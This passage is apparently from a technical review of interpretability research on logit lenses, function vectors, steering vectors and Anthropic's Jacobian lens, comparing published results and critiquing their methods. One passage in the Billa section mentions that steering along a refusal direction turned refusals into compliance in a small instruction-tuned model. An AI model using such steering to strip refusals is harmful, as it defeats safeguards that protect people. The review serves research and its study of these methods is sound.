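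The experiment with sounds also required a conversion, in this case from an animal to its class. Wu and colleagues gave SALMONN, a model that takes audio and text, 1,000 recordings of animals and asked whether each animal was a mammal. At layer 13, they added the unembedding direction of a different animal and subtracted that of the real one. Edits from mammals to other animals shifted the answers toward *no*, and the reverse edits shifted them toward *yes*, which rules out a general bias toward either answer. Because these shifts depend on the conversion from animal to class, the later layers apparently used the animal's direction. But even the strongest edits from mammals to other animals left the average probability of *yes* above one half.

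In the most convincing of these experiments, Wu and colleagues showed images with two colours to Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both images and text. At the positions of one colour, they replaced the activations with the unembedding direction of a new colour minus that of the old one. They then asked the model which two colours were in the image, and counted a success only if it named both the new colour and the unedited one. An edit that just made the model more likely to say *green* everywhere would often make it get the other colour wrong. Success rates exceeded 80% at the best starting layer, over 48 combinations of four colours.

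The answer comes at a different position from the edited patches, so there is no direct path between them, and attention has to carry the colour from the patches to the answer. The case for uncorrected unembedding directions should be weakest in this setting. Wu and colleagues replaced the activations at the starting layer and at every layer after it, so success with an early start doesn't show that early layers can read the direction, because the model may have read it only at a later layer that received the same vector.

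There was little evidence in Chameleon's own activations that this would work. With ordinary photographs, the logit lens gave the correct label for an image patch a higher probability than a random label at only one middle layer, and that difference wasn't statistically significant. In the middle and upper layers, nouns from the right caption scored higher than nouns from a wrong one, but their probabilities stayed below about 0.1%. A word's unembedding direction can evidently be effective even at positions where the logit lens barely detects the word.

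## Function vectors that steer a model without being readable as tokens

All the edits so far that used token vectors started from a word someone wanted the model to produce or represent. Researchers can also start from a task. Given the prompt "big: small, hot: cold, fast:", a language model will usually output *slow*, although the prompt doesn't name the task and the model's weights don't change. This is *in-context learning*. By the last token, the model must represent both the relation the examples share and the word to apply it to. A *function vector* is a direction that carries the relation. If someone adds it while the model processes "fast:" with no examples, the model still outputs the opposite.

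### Extracting a task from its examples

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) first averaged the layer-12 activations of GPT-J, a 28-layer model, at the last token of many prompts that demonstrated antonyms. When they added this average to the model's activations on prompts without examples, the model produced the right antonym 24.3% of the time.

They got a better vector from attention heads. First they recorded each head's average output on prompts that demonstrated a task. Then they shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompts no longer showed a consistent task, and put one head's recorded average back in. If the probability of the right answer rose, that head was carrying information about the task. The function vector for task $t$ is the sum over the ten most influential heads,

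$$v_t = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t},$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of heads and $\bar a^{\,t}$ is a head's average output on the task. So these vectors are activation-derived, and no word's unembedding direction goes into them.

Adding the vectors at layer 9 raised GPT-J's accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% when the prompt had no examples. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions that the model gets right when it sees ten examples. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J normally continues 'The word "daily" means' with *every day*, but with the English-to-French vector it continued with *tous les jours*.

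### Rebuilding a function vector from its tokens

A function vector might simply raise the scores of all possible answer words. To test this, Todd and colleagues applied the logit lens to each vector. The results seemed to support the idea. The past-tense vector decoded to *received*, *changed* and *killed*, and the vector for capitals to *Moscow*, *Bangkok* and *Paris*. The antonym vector decoded to words about reversal, such as *negate*, but the French vector decoded to nonsense.

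"Function Vectors in Large Language Models" then tested whether the tokens a function vector decodes to are enough to explain its effect on the model. For each task, the paper searched for a new vector that decoded to the same probabilities as the function vector, matching either the top 100 tokens or the whole vocabulary, and added it to GPT-J in place of the original.

| Task | Function vector | Rebuilt from top 100 tokens | Rebuilt from all tokens |
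|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capital letters | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Countries to capitals | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Present to past tense | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Singular to plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

Vectors rebuilt from the top 100 tokens recovered almost none of the effect for four of the six tasks, even though they matched their target probabilities almost perfectly. They recovered much of the effect for capitals, where knowing that the answer is a capital city already narrows the options a lot.

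The last column is harder to interpret. GPT-J has far more tokens than dimensions, so a vector that matched every token's probability exactly would generally have to equal the original, except in its length and mean, which the normalisation removes. An exact match therefore couldn't show whether the vector works through tokens. The rebuilt vectors performed worse than the originals because the match was only approximate, or perhaps because their lengths were wrong. Even when the errors in the probabilities are small, the vector can have large errors along directions that barely affect the unembedding's output, and the middle layers may use those directions.

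### How a vector can carry an instruction

The antonym task gives a neat argument against a function vector being a fixed step from one word to another. Suppose adding $v$ to the vector for *big* gave the vector for *small*. Since *big* is also the opposite of *small*, adding $v$ again should lead back to *big*:

$$e_{\text{big}} + v = e_{\text{small}},\qquad e_{\text{small}} + v = e_{\text{big}},$$

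which together give $2v = 0$. Yet a single antonym vector works in both directions, so the later layers have to treat it differently depending on the word.

The function vectors worked best when added in early and middle layers, and their effect fell to almost nothing about two thirds of the way through the model. This also suggests that they don't work by promoting words along the direct path to the output, because if they did, adding them in late layers should work too.

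Todd and colleagues also looked at which words the vectors promoted. With *South Africa* as the input, the vector for capitals raised the log-probability of *Pret*, the first piece of *Pretoria*, by 4.7. *Moscow* and *Paris*, two of the vector's own top tokens, rose by only about 1. With *Syria* as the input, *Damascus* rose most.

A very small model can do the same. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the directions for South Africa and Syria, and let $t$ stand for "give the capital". All three have length one, and they are at right angles to each other and to the unembedding directions of the two capitals. A later layer has one neuron per country, which adds

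$$\max(0,\; c_i^\top h + t^\top h - 1.5)\; u_{\text{capital}(i)}$$

to the activation $h$. If $h = c_1$, the first neuron's input is $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$, so it stays off. Adding $t$ raises its input to 0.5, and it writes *Pretoria*. Syria's neuron gets $1 - 1.5$ and still does nothing. If $h = c_2$, adding the same $t$ produces *Damascus*.

The direct path from $t$ adds nothing to either capital's score, so decoding $t$ couldn't reveal what it does. In a real model the unembedding rows usually span the whole space, so some tokens would score highest, but they could be arbitrary. Adding $t$ after the layer with these neurons would have no effect. The Jacobian at $h = c_1$ wouldn't show the effect of $t$ either, because both neurons are off there and stay off under a small enough change to $h$.

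### Steering and reading in six models

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) compares steering with readability on a larger scale. It covers 12 tasks, including antonyms, plurals, capitals, the colours of objects and the first letters of words. The six models are the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Each task has eight templates, such as "The capital of {X} is" and "capital({X}) =". Testing each template's vector on the other seven gives 56 directed pairs per task for each model, or 4,032 across all tasks and models.

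Each of the study's vectors is the difference between the mean activation on 15 prompts with examples and the mean activation on the same 15 questions without them, computed separately at every layer. The vectors mostly still worked with other prompt templates. In the base version of Llama, accuracy for the past tense fell from 89% on the original template to 79% on the others, and accuracy for antonyms stayed at 74%.

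To measure readability, the study applied the logit lens to prompts without examples and checked whether the right answer was among the top ten tokens. A task counts as steerable or readable in a model if the relevant accuracy exceeds 10% at the best layer. This gives 72 combinations of task and model:

| | Steerable | Not steerable |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | 58 | 3 |
| Not readable | 10 | 1 |

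The study had expected the opposite imbalance, with answers that were readable but that steering couldn't bring out. The largest gaps are striking. In the instruction-tuned Llama, steering produced the right first letter 96% of the time, while the lens found it at most 4.7% of the time. For capitals in the base Llama, the figures were 88% and 5.6%. (The 88% comes from the best template, and the average over all eight was 66.5%.)

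In the examples that the study highlights, steering worked best at layers 2 to 8, but answers became readable only at layers 28 to 32. Averaged over all tasks, the best layer for steering was later, at about 11 of 32 in the base Llama and 21 of 42 in Gemma. Where both could be measured, the median gap between the best steering layer and the first layer where the answer was readable was 12 layers. We would expect such a gap if the vector starts a computation that takes many layers to finish.

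Vectors with more than 90% accuracy also decoded to incoherent tokens. The top tokens for the past tense included *deo*, *aber* and *aday*, and across the models at most 3.5% of the top 50 tokens were correct answers to the task. The 2023 past-tense vector did decode to past-tense verbs, although *Steerable but Not Decodable* presents its finding as a replication of the 2023 result. The extraction method may explain the difference. The 2023 vectors contain only the outputs of heads chosen for their effect on the answer, while a difference of means also includes whatever else changes when examples make the prompt longer.

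The ten cases are weaker evidence than they appear, because the lens was applied to the model without steering. Without examples or steering, the base Llama named the right capital only 8% of the time, so it isn't surprising that the lens couldn't find an answer the model was unlikely to give. These cases show that a vector can bring out an answer that wasn't readable beforehand, but they don't show that the answer stayed unreadable during steering. The ten are also a minority, and *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* found that readability generally predicts steering success.

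### Looking for the answer with other decoders

The answer might have been present in the unsteered activations in a form that the unembedding can't read. As a first check, the study used a simplified tuned lens, whose learned correction at each layer is

$$T_\ell(h) = (1 + \delta_\ell) \odot h + b_\ell,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The correction closed only 1 of 14 gaps. That was first letters in the instruction-tuned Llama, where readability rose from 4.7% to 12.8%, just over the threshold.

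The number of gaps grew from 10 to 14, apparently because the study changed how it scored one task, rewriting a sentence with the opposite sentiment. The first count treated this task as readable if the activation leaned toward the right sentiment, which is much easier than ranking the right word in the top ten. The results suggest that the second count required the word itself. By that standard, the task isn't readable in five models, and the function vector can steer it in four of those.

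This check doesn't rule out representation drift, because the correction is diagonal. It can stretch or shift each coordinate but can't move information from one coordinate to another. If an early layer stores *Paris* in coordinate 2 and the unembedding reads it from coordinate 1, rescaling coordinate 2 won't make it readable. This restriction seems to make a failure to find the answer weaker evidence, because the test includes fewer decoders, though the study's appendix presents it as making the evidence stronger. The correction improved Gemma's fit by only 2.8%, which the study interprets as a sign that Gemma's layers already nearly share the unembedding's coordinates. But a diagonal correction would also improve the fit little if the layers' coordinates were rotated relative to the unembedding's.

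As a second check, the study trained a small neural network to predict the answer from the activations and tested it on inputs left out of training. To measure how well a network could do by guessing common answers, the study trained another on shuffled answers. An answer counted as found only if the first network beat this control by at least five percentage points. By that standard, the network closed five of the original ten gaps. The clearest case was first letters in the instruction-tuned Gemma, where the network found the letter 91% of the time, compared with 35% for the control and 8% for the logit lens. At least some of the information was therefore present in the activations in a form that the logit lens missed.

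Four of the five remaining gaps don't show that the information was absent. Three involve the colours of objects, and there are only about eight colours, so a network with ten guesses can be right almost every time without using any information about the object. The fourth involves synonyms, where the network has to learn from scratch when to produce each token, and most of the test words probably have answers that never appeared in training. The same weakness shows up where the answer is known to be readable. In the base Gemma, the logit lens found the past tense of 67% of verbs, and the network found none. Only the fifth gap seems to be a fair failure. It involves first letters in the base Llama, and the network scored 33% while the control scored 31%.

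### Vectors that a rotation makes readable

In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025), Yang, Cho and colleagues give more direct evidence that a diagonal correction misses something. They used gradient descent to train vectors that make a model answer correctly when added to its activations. Averaged over seven tasks, a vector trained for the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B reached 83.5% accuracy, while a function vector reached 37.3%. Trained vectors also had some effect in late layers, where extracted vectors fail.

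For a task in which the model labels film reviews *positive* or *negative*, vectors trained for early layers decoded to random tokens, and those trained for late layers decoded to words related to the task. To find out what happened in between, Yang and colleagues fitted a matrix $W$ that predicts how a vector $\theta$ added at a given layer changes the activation at the top. Any such matrix can be split into a rotation $Q$ and a stretch $\Sigma$:

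$$W = Q\Sigma.$$

Applying only the rotation made the early vectors decode to task-related words too. The rotation got smaller with depth and was close to zero for late vectors.

This is consistent with early layers storing the labels in rotated coordinates, but doesn't establish it, because $W$, like the Jacobian, describes what the later layers do to an added vector. If those layers turn an instruction into a preference for *positive* and *negative*, $W$ will include that step even if nothing in the early layer represented those words.

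Instructions and answers are also hard to tell apart in tasks with fixed labels, because favouring those labels is a large part of the task. A vector trained on judging whether one sentence follows from another scored 46% on a second task with the same labels, *true* and *false*, and at most 1.3% on five tasks with other answers. This ambiguity doesn't arise when the task is to name a country's capital. A fixed matrix applied to a fixed vector gives a single result, so no rotation could turn the capital vector into *Pretoria* for one country and *Damascus* for another.

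If labels matter this much, their unembedding directions should be useful parts of a task vector. Horiba, Cho and Yakoh (2026), in *Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components*, split task vectors into a part along the sum of the labels' unembedding directions, a part along the difference between the correct label and the others, and a remainder. They then searched for better weights for the first two parts, scaling each from 0 to 2 times its original size while keeping the dose at 1.

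Reweighting improved accuracy in middle and late layers but did little in early ones. Many of the largest gains came at the very last layer, where unembedding directions keep their meaning by construction. In lower layers of the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B, most gains were small. For example, accuracy on new examples of a news-sorting task rose from 59.0% to 63.2% at layer 11. The exception was a task on the sentiment of financial news, where reweighting a vector taken from instructions at layer 15 raised accuracy from 13.0% to 56.8%. Reweighting along random directions also helped sometimes, but less reliably.

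The lack of early gains doesn't show that label directions are ineffective in early layers. The search could at most double the task vector's existing components along those directions, which were almost zero in those layers. To test whether the directions are effective there, Horiba and colleagues would have had to add them in substantial amounts.

### What becomes readable after steering

If a function vector starts a computation, the answer might become readable in later layers. *Steerable but Not Decodable* tested this by applying the logit lens again after steering, and the results differed by model family. In instruction-tuned Mistral, the share of object colours readable with the lens rose from about 1% to 92%. In Llama and Gemma, readability barely changed on the tasks that had been steerable but unreadable. In base Llama, readability for capitals peaked at 7.8%, although steering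 produced the right answer up to 88% of the time.

The study suggests that Mistral's vectors write answers into the part of the activation that the unembedding reads, while those in Llama and Gemma change how later layers process information. But the contrast is only partial, since capitals stayed almost unreadable in Mistral too. And in the base Llama, answers tended to become more readable on the tasks that the vectors steered better (a correlation of 0.84 across all 12 tasks).

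The Llama figures are also hard to compare, because steering and the lens were scored differently. Steering counted as a success if the answer appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, while the lens looked only for the answer's first token in the next position. If steering had made the right capital the next token 88% of the time, the lens would have found it at the last layer, assuming this analysis included that layer, as the analysis without steering did. In most of the successes the lens did not find it, so probably either the model wrote something else first, such as a line break or *the*, or the lens was looking for the wrong token. Some of the difference between model families may just come from how they begin their answers.

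Function vectors show that decoded tokens are a poor test of a direction in the early layers. Decoding shows only a vector's effect along the direct path to the output, while a function vector works mainly along the indirect path through later layers. Some vectors that decode to incoherent tokens work over 90% of the time. Coherent tokens can also mislead, since a vector can decode to *Moscow* when the model outputs *Pretoria*. A better test is to add the vector to several different inputs and see whether the output changes with the input. For the same reason, a function vector that works at layer 5 is not evidence that layer 5 can use a word's unembedding direction.

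## When logit-lens accuracy predicts that steering will work

Function vectors can steer a model from its early layers even when the logit lens can't find the answer at any layer. In Jayadev Billa's *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, by contrast, edits worked where the logit lens could read the answer and failed in the middle layers, where it couldn't. The results differ partly because function vectors add a task while Billa's edits add an answer, and probably also because of how strong the edits were.

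### The linear accessibility profile

Billa used prompts with single-token answers, such as "2 + 5 = " and "The opposite of hot is". *Logit-lens accuracy* at a layer is the share of prompts for which the lens ranks the right answer first:

$$A(\ell) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_w z_w\big(h_\ell^{(i)}\big) = t_i\Big],$$

where $t_i$ is the answer to prompt $i$, $z_w$ is the lens's score for token $w$, and the bracket counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if not. This is a strict test, because the answer has to beat every other token in the vocabulary (about 256,000 in Gemma-2-2B).

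A concept's *linear accessibility profile* consists of three numbers for each layer. The first is logit-lens accuracy. The second, the *probe gap*, is how much more often the right answer ranks first if a small trained neural network adjusts the activation before the unembedding is applied. The third, the *sensitivity*, is how much the model's output scores change when a small random vector is added to the activation, per unit of that vector's length.

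For the steering tests, Billa chose a target answer for each of five groups of prompts, such as *9* for sums. At every layer, Billa subtracted the mean activation for prompts with other answers from the mean for prompts with the target answer. Adding this difference to the activations for the other prompts should make the target more likely, so Billa measured success by the rise in its probability. The unembedding matrix helps predict whether these activation-derived edits will work but isn't used to make them, so the study doesn't test unembedding directions as edits. Some of the means also come from very few prompts, with only four for the target *thin* and three for *dark*.

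### What happened in Gemma-2-2B

Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers. In all five groups, logit-lens accuracy was zero from layer 0 to layer 15 and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. For sums, it was 0.4% at layer 20, 26% at layer 21 and 69% at layer 23.

For sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,", the neural network was right 91% of the time at layer 5, while the logit lens stayed at zero until layer 18. Billa takes this as a sign that the early layers encode the answer nonlinearly. But a network that can detect *Wednesday* can itself learn that *Thursday* comes next. Its accuracy on sequences passed 50% at layer 1, when the model had barely started its own computation. Billa also didn't train a second network on shuffled answers, the control that exposed several misleading results in *Steerable but Not Decodable*.

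The information could also be linear but lie along directions other than the unembedding's. Billa reports that a simple linear classifier scored above 93% at every layer, including layer 0, but this score is weak evidence for that explanation. The classifier seems to have been trained to separate prompts with the target answer from the rest. Only 10 of the 433 sequences had the target answer, so a classifier that always predicted "no" would have scored 98% on them.

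The steering results closely matched the logit-lens results. At layer 13, the middle of the model, no edit raised the target's probability by more than 0.006. At the layer with the highest logit-lens accuracy, the edits raised it by 0.157 to 0.386 in four of the five groups. The exception was geography, where accuracy peaked at the last layer but the edit worked best at layer 22. In a separate demonstration, Billa steered prompts about London toward Paris. At layer 22, the model continued "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France", but the same kind of edit at layer 13 didn't change the text.

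### From layers to concepts

Billa built 25 controlled families of prompts to predict which concepts an edit can promote. Each family has two possible answers, such as *Europe* and *Asia* or *hot* and *cold*, with similar numbers of prompts for each answer and the same templates throughout. The main analysis uses up to 24 families in five models, from Pythia-2.8B to Llama-3.1-8B. The rank correlation between a family's peak logit-lens accuracy and its largest rise in probability from an edit was between 0.86 and 0.91. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, the *Europe* and *Asia* family had a peak accuracy of 41% and a rise of 0.198, while the *dangerous* and *safe* family had a peak of zero and a rise of 0.001.

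Billa summarises the results as three regimes:

| Neural network | Logit lens | Billa's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| fails | fails | the concept is absent, so no steering method can work |
| succeeds | fails | the concept is present, but a difference of means can't steer it |
| succeeds | succeeds | a difference of means works |

The experiments support the last row best. The first row goes well beyond them, since Billa tried only differences of means, and a probe's failure doesn't show that information is absent. The middle row includes the suggestion that sparse autoencoder features might succeed where a difference of means fails, but Billa didn't test this.

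Refusal doesn't fit neatly into the table because no single token stands for it. Billa measured how well a difference of means between harmful and harmless requests separated the two, instead of using logit-lens accuracy. Steering with that direction could turn refusals into compliance in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Yet Billa argues in the same paper that a trained classifier's accuracy is a poor predictor of whether steering will work.

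### Does the direct path explain the correlation?

Billa's explanation starts from the claim that the model's readout is approximately linear. If $C$ stands for the final normalisation followed by the unembedding, then

$$C(h_\ell + d) \approx C(h_\ell) + C(d),$$

and an edit works if $C(d)$ gives the target token a high score. High logit-lens accuracy would mean that the concept already lies along directions the unembedding reads, so a difference of means should lie along them too.

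This describes only the direct path and leaves out whatever later layers compute from the edit. The omission should matter little near the final layer, but at layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, twelve layers still follow.

Some evidence supports the argument. In three models, the target's score in $C(d)$ had a rank correlation of 0.73 to 0.84 with the rise in the target's probability. The argument also explains why steering toward *odd* barely worked, even though the families for *even* and *odd* had a peak accuracy of 27%. *Odd* ranked only about 13,000th in $C(d)$.

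But logit-lens accuracy was the better predictor, at 0.86 to 0.90 in the same models, although it contains no information about the edit. If the direct path fully explained whether steering works, the edit's projection should predict it at least as well. The projection may do worse because $C$ normalises $d$ and so discards its length, or because logit-lens accuracy also reflects how well the model can do the task.

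A more direct test comes from Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*. They gave models a request and a list of 15 tools, and tried to change which tool's name the model wrote. Their main edit was the difference between the mean activations for two tools, added at the last token of the prompt. They then removed its component along $u_b - u_a$, the difference between the unembedding directions for the first tokens of the two names, and restored the original length. After that, the direct path can't favour the new name over the old one, because

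$$(u_b - u_a)^\top d = 0.$$

For comparison, they added $u_b - u_a$ itself, scaled to the same length. The table shows how many of the 210 pairs of tools switched successfully, on a list where every name starts with a different token.

| Model | Depth | Difference of means | Same, component removed | $u_b - u_a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 61% | 108 | 101 | 37 |
| Gemma 3 4B | last layer | 187 | 1 | 210 |
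| Qwen 3 4B | 69% | 123 | 103 | 69 |
| Qwen 3 4B | last layer | 188 | 2 | 210 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 63 | 60 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | last layer | 165 | 1 | 210 |

Random vectors of the same length never switched more than three pairs. At the last layer, the component along the unembedding directions produced almost all of the effect, as Billa's argument requires. In the middle layers, removing that component barely changed the effect, so the edits must have worked through later layers. This is strong evidence that a difference of means doesn't need to align with the target token's unembedding direction to steer the model.

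The difference of means had its largest advantage at the layers in the middle rows, and this advantage was limited to a small part of each model. At 70% of Gemma's depth, $u_b - u_a$ already switched 203 pairs, compared with 170 for the difference of means. In the first 40% of all three models, neither edit switched more than two pairs.

### How much of the prediction is depth or competence?

In Gemma-2-2B, logit-lens accuracy and steering success are both near zero in most layers and rise toward the last ones, so they would correlate across layers even if accuracy carried no information specific to a concept. Billa controlled for this by removing a linear effect of layer number. The correlation pooled over all five groups fell from 0.78 to 0.51, and the correlation within individual groups remained significant in four of the five.

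A linear control for depth doesn't fully remove its effect when the curves have this shape. Suppose accuracy and steering success are both zero up to layer 17 and then rise in equal steps, in the same way for every concept. After the linear trend is removed from each, the remainders are identical and the partial correlation is 1, even though accuracy adds no information beyond depth. Billa also shuffled the steering results among layers 10,000 times and never got a correlation as high as the real one, but shuffling also removes the shared rise with depth, so this test doesn't rule out depth as the explanation.

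Two other results in the paper suggest that depth explains a lot. The sensitivity measure, which uses random vectors and no information about the target word, correlated more strongly with steering success than logit-lens accuracy did in three of the five groups. This correlation was negative, meaning that edits worked better where sensitivity was lower. Steering at the second-to-last layer worked as well as choosing the layer by logit-lens accuracy in three groups, and was 92% and 79% as effective in the other two. For these tasks, always steering near the top would have worked nearly as well as using the lens, and both clearly beat steering in the middle layers.

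The comparison between concepts uses each family's best layer, which avoids the problem of depth. But many families have values near zero for both accuracy and steering, which raises the correlation. Among families with a peak accuracy above 10%, the correlation was only 0.50 in Pythia-2.8B (9 families) and 0.52 in Gemma-2-2B (12 families). It stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three models.

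The model's competence at the task is harder to rule out as an explanation. If a model would never answer a question with *edible* or *inedible*, those words won't show up in the logit lens, and a modest edit won't produce them. Logit-lens accuracy in Gemma-2-2B was 47% to 95% on prompts that the model answered correctly, and at most 17% on the others. *Steerable but Not Decodable* found that a model's unsteered accuracy correlated with steering success across tasks (correlations of 0.72 to 0.87). Billa doesn't report whether the lens predicts steering success better than unsteered accuracy does.

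The results across models also fit this explanation. Logit-lens accuracy in Gemma-2-2B predicted steering in Llama-3.1-8B with a correlation of 0.88, nearly as well as Llama's own logit-lens accuracy did (0.91). Billa suggests that models trained on similar data organise concepts similarly. But some prompts may be easier for every model, which would produce the same pattern.

It is also unclear how far the prediction extends beyond the controlled families. Across families with different prompt formats and numbers of answers, the correlation was 0.18 and not significant. Billa attributes the weak correlation to those differences, which is plausible, but the concepts people want to steer will usually differ in the same ways. All the answers were also single tokens, so the main results don't cover properties like politeness that no single token expresses.

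### Answers, tasks and doses

The experiments with answers and those with function vectors differ in several ways at once:

| | Billa's answer edits | Function vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Vector | prompts with one answer minus prompts with others | prompts with examples minus prompts without |
| Intended output | the same word for every prompt | a different word for each prompt |
| Strength | not stated for the main tests | the best of at least eight, from 0.5 to 5 |
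| Steering score | rise in one token's probability | right answer within a few tokens |
| Reading score | answer ranked first | answer in the top ten |

The evidence suggests that the difference between an answer and a task explains much of this. An edit that makes a model say *9* whatever the sum can rely on the direct path, and it works better when few later layers can interfere. A function vector, which represents a task, needs later layers to combine it with the input.

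Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, found the same dependence on later layers with a different kind of vector. They trained vectors to reproduce models' gains from reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, and added the same vector for every input. These vectors worked well in low and middle layers but poorly near the output. Letting the vector's strength, but not its direction, vary with the activation improved the results at all four late layers tested. The same number of extra parameters didn't bring the same improvement when they couldn't respond to the input. So vectors for tasks seem to do badly in late layers because too little computation remains to adapt them to the input.

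The choice of prompts for the lens also matters. Billa's prompts state the task clearly, and Gemma-2-2B answered 60% to 78% of them correctly. The function-vector study applied the lens to prompts without examples, which often didn't get the model to do the task. In Llama-3.1-8B, Billa's logit lens ranked the right answer first for 68% of geography prompts, while in the function-vector study the right capital rarely reached the top ten. The questions differed, but a gap this large suggests that the lens was mostly detecting whether the model was already doing the task. If so, lens accuracy can't predict the effect of a vector that makes the model start doing the task.

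Billa's practical rule therefore doesn't carry over to function vectors. Under that rule, a difference of means will have a negligible effect if peak logit-lens accuracy is below 5%. Peak accuracy for first letters in the instruction-tuned Llama was below 5%, yet a function vector made the model output them almost every time.

The two studies disagree less than they appear to, because they score steering differently. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, steering succeeded in 95% of the cases where the logit lens could decode the answer and in 91% of the cases where it couldn't. Almost every task counted as steerable under the study's 10% threshold, so there was little chance of finding that decodability predicts success. Billa's rank correlations compare degrees of success, so they can detect a relation between decodability and steering that the threshold would miss.

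None of this explains why Billa's edits failed in the middle layers. Unembedding directions can steer a model there, since Zahedi and colleagues made Gemma-3-4B-it output a chosen word by pushing activations along that word's unembedding direction from layers 6 to 8 onward. Each push was as long as the activation itself. In the same model, Wu and colleagues found that unembedding directions switched almost no tool names at layers 10 to 16. Their edits were probably much smaller, at only 0.7 times the distance between two tools' mean activations. The tasks also differed, but the size of the edits seems the most likely reason for the different results.

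Steering strength matters for differences of means as well. At layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B, on the original list of tool names, steering switched 3 of 210 pairs at a strength of 0.3, 89 at 0.7 and 188 at 2. (This comparison included no random vectors at strengths above 0.7.) Testing only the lowest strength would have suggested that this layer couldn't be steered.

Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, make this a general objection to testing every concept at one layer and strength. They found that some concepts work over a wide range of settings and others only in a narrow one, so a failure at one setting may only mean that the concept needs a different one. They also predict good layers without using the unembedding matrix or checking whether the concept is readable as a token. For each concept, they compute 500 differences between pairs of activations at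 the end of the prompt, and measure how closely the differences point in the same direction. Searching only the 15 layers where the differences were most closely aligned cut the number of trials needed to get within 5% of the best result by about 40% on average.

Billa's middle-layer edits may have been too weak, but this is still a conjecture because the paper doesn't give their dose. Later layers may instead have removed the edits. In *Stories in Space* (2026), editing a single layer along the weights of a linear probe for happiness had an effect that faded within a few layers and didn't change the model's behaviour, but editing a range of layers had an effect that lasted to the output. The difference of means at layer 13 may also have been a poor direction, especially if attention hadn't yet brought the relevant information to the last token. Repeating Billa's layer 13 edits at a range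 of doses, and comparing them with edits along unembedding directions of the same length, would help to separate these explanations.

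## The Jacobian lens in Claude and the dispute over GPT-2

In the middle layers of three open models, a difference of means switched the model's choice of tool more often than an unembedding direction of the same length did. A token-derived direction can be improved by correcting it for the layer. For a small edit to a single text, the best direction is $J^\top u_w$, the unembedding direction carried back through the Jacobian of the later layers. But each text has its own Jacobian, so a word's direction varies from text to text. In July 2026 a team at Anthropic averaged the Jacobians of a thousand texts. They call the result the Jacobian lens, or *J-lens*, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares it with the older lenses in several Claude models.

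### One matrix for each layer

For each layer $\ell$, Gurnee and colleagues compute

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $h_{L,t'}$ is the activation at the top of the model at position $t'$. The average runs over texts, over positions $t$, and over every $t'$ that is the same as $t$ or later. To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's own final normalisation and unembedding. Up to a constant, token $w$'s score is

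$$z_w = \frac{u_w^\top J_\ell h_\ell}{\sigma(J_\ell h_\ell)} = \frac{(J_\ell^\top u_w)^\top h_\ell}{\sigma(J_\ell h_\ell)}.$$

The J-lens ranks tokens using $J_\ell^\top u_w$, the *J-lens direction* of token $w$, where the logit lens uses $u_w$. The two lenses are the same if $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix.

The computation goes as follows:

1. Run the model on a text and store the activations at every layer and position.
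2. Pick one coordinate of the top activation and add up its values over all positions in the text.
3. Use backpropagation (the method that computes gradients during training) to find how fast this sum changes with each coordinate of each stored activation.
4. For each layer, average these rates over positions. This gives one row of that layer's matrix.
5. Repeat for the other coordinates to get the full matrix for this text.
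6. Average the matrices over all the texts.

Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so an activation can't affect earlier positions, and they add nothing to the sum in step 2. Summing over later positions instead of averaging makes the matrix's entries larger, but the final normalisation removes the difference. Each of the thousand 128-token texts needs one backward pass per coordinate. This is a lot of computation, but it happens only once per model. Afterwards, reading an activation takes a single matrix multiplication before the unembedding.

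For Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues stop the Jacobian at the second-to-last layer by default because including the last layer sometimes made the readings noisier.

### Effects on later words

The average over later positions is easy to overlook in the formula, but it changes what the lens measures. A text of 128 tokens has 8,256 pairs of positions with $t' \ge t$, and the two positions are the same in only 128 of them, or 1.6%. The direct path contributes only to those pairs:

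$$J_\ell \approx 0.016\,(I + \bar R_\ell) + 0.984\,\bar A_\ell.$$

Here $\bar R_\ell$ is the average indirect effect at the same position, and $\bar A_\ell$ is the average effect on later positions, which travels only through attention. The effect on any one distant position is probably small, so the same-position pairs should contribute more than 1.6% of the result. Still, the direct path is the main reason to expect $u_w$ to work at an earlier layer, and the J-lens gives it little weight.

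Anthropic invited Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, to review the work. Nanda's *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* (2026) uses the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" to explain why later positions should help. At the word *Jordan*, a model retrieves much of its stored information about him, including *basketball*, before it reaches the words *the sport of*. *Basketball* is unlikely to be the next word but likely to appear soon after. The logit lens scores only the next word, whereas a Jacobian from *Jordan* to the later word *of* can pick up the direction that stands for basketball.

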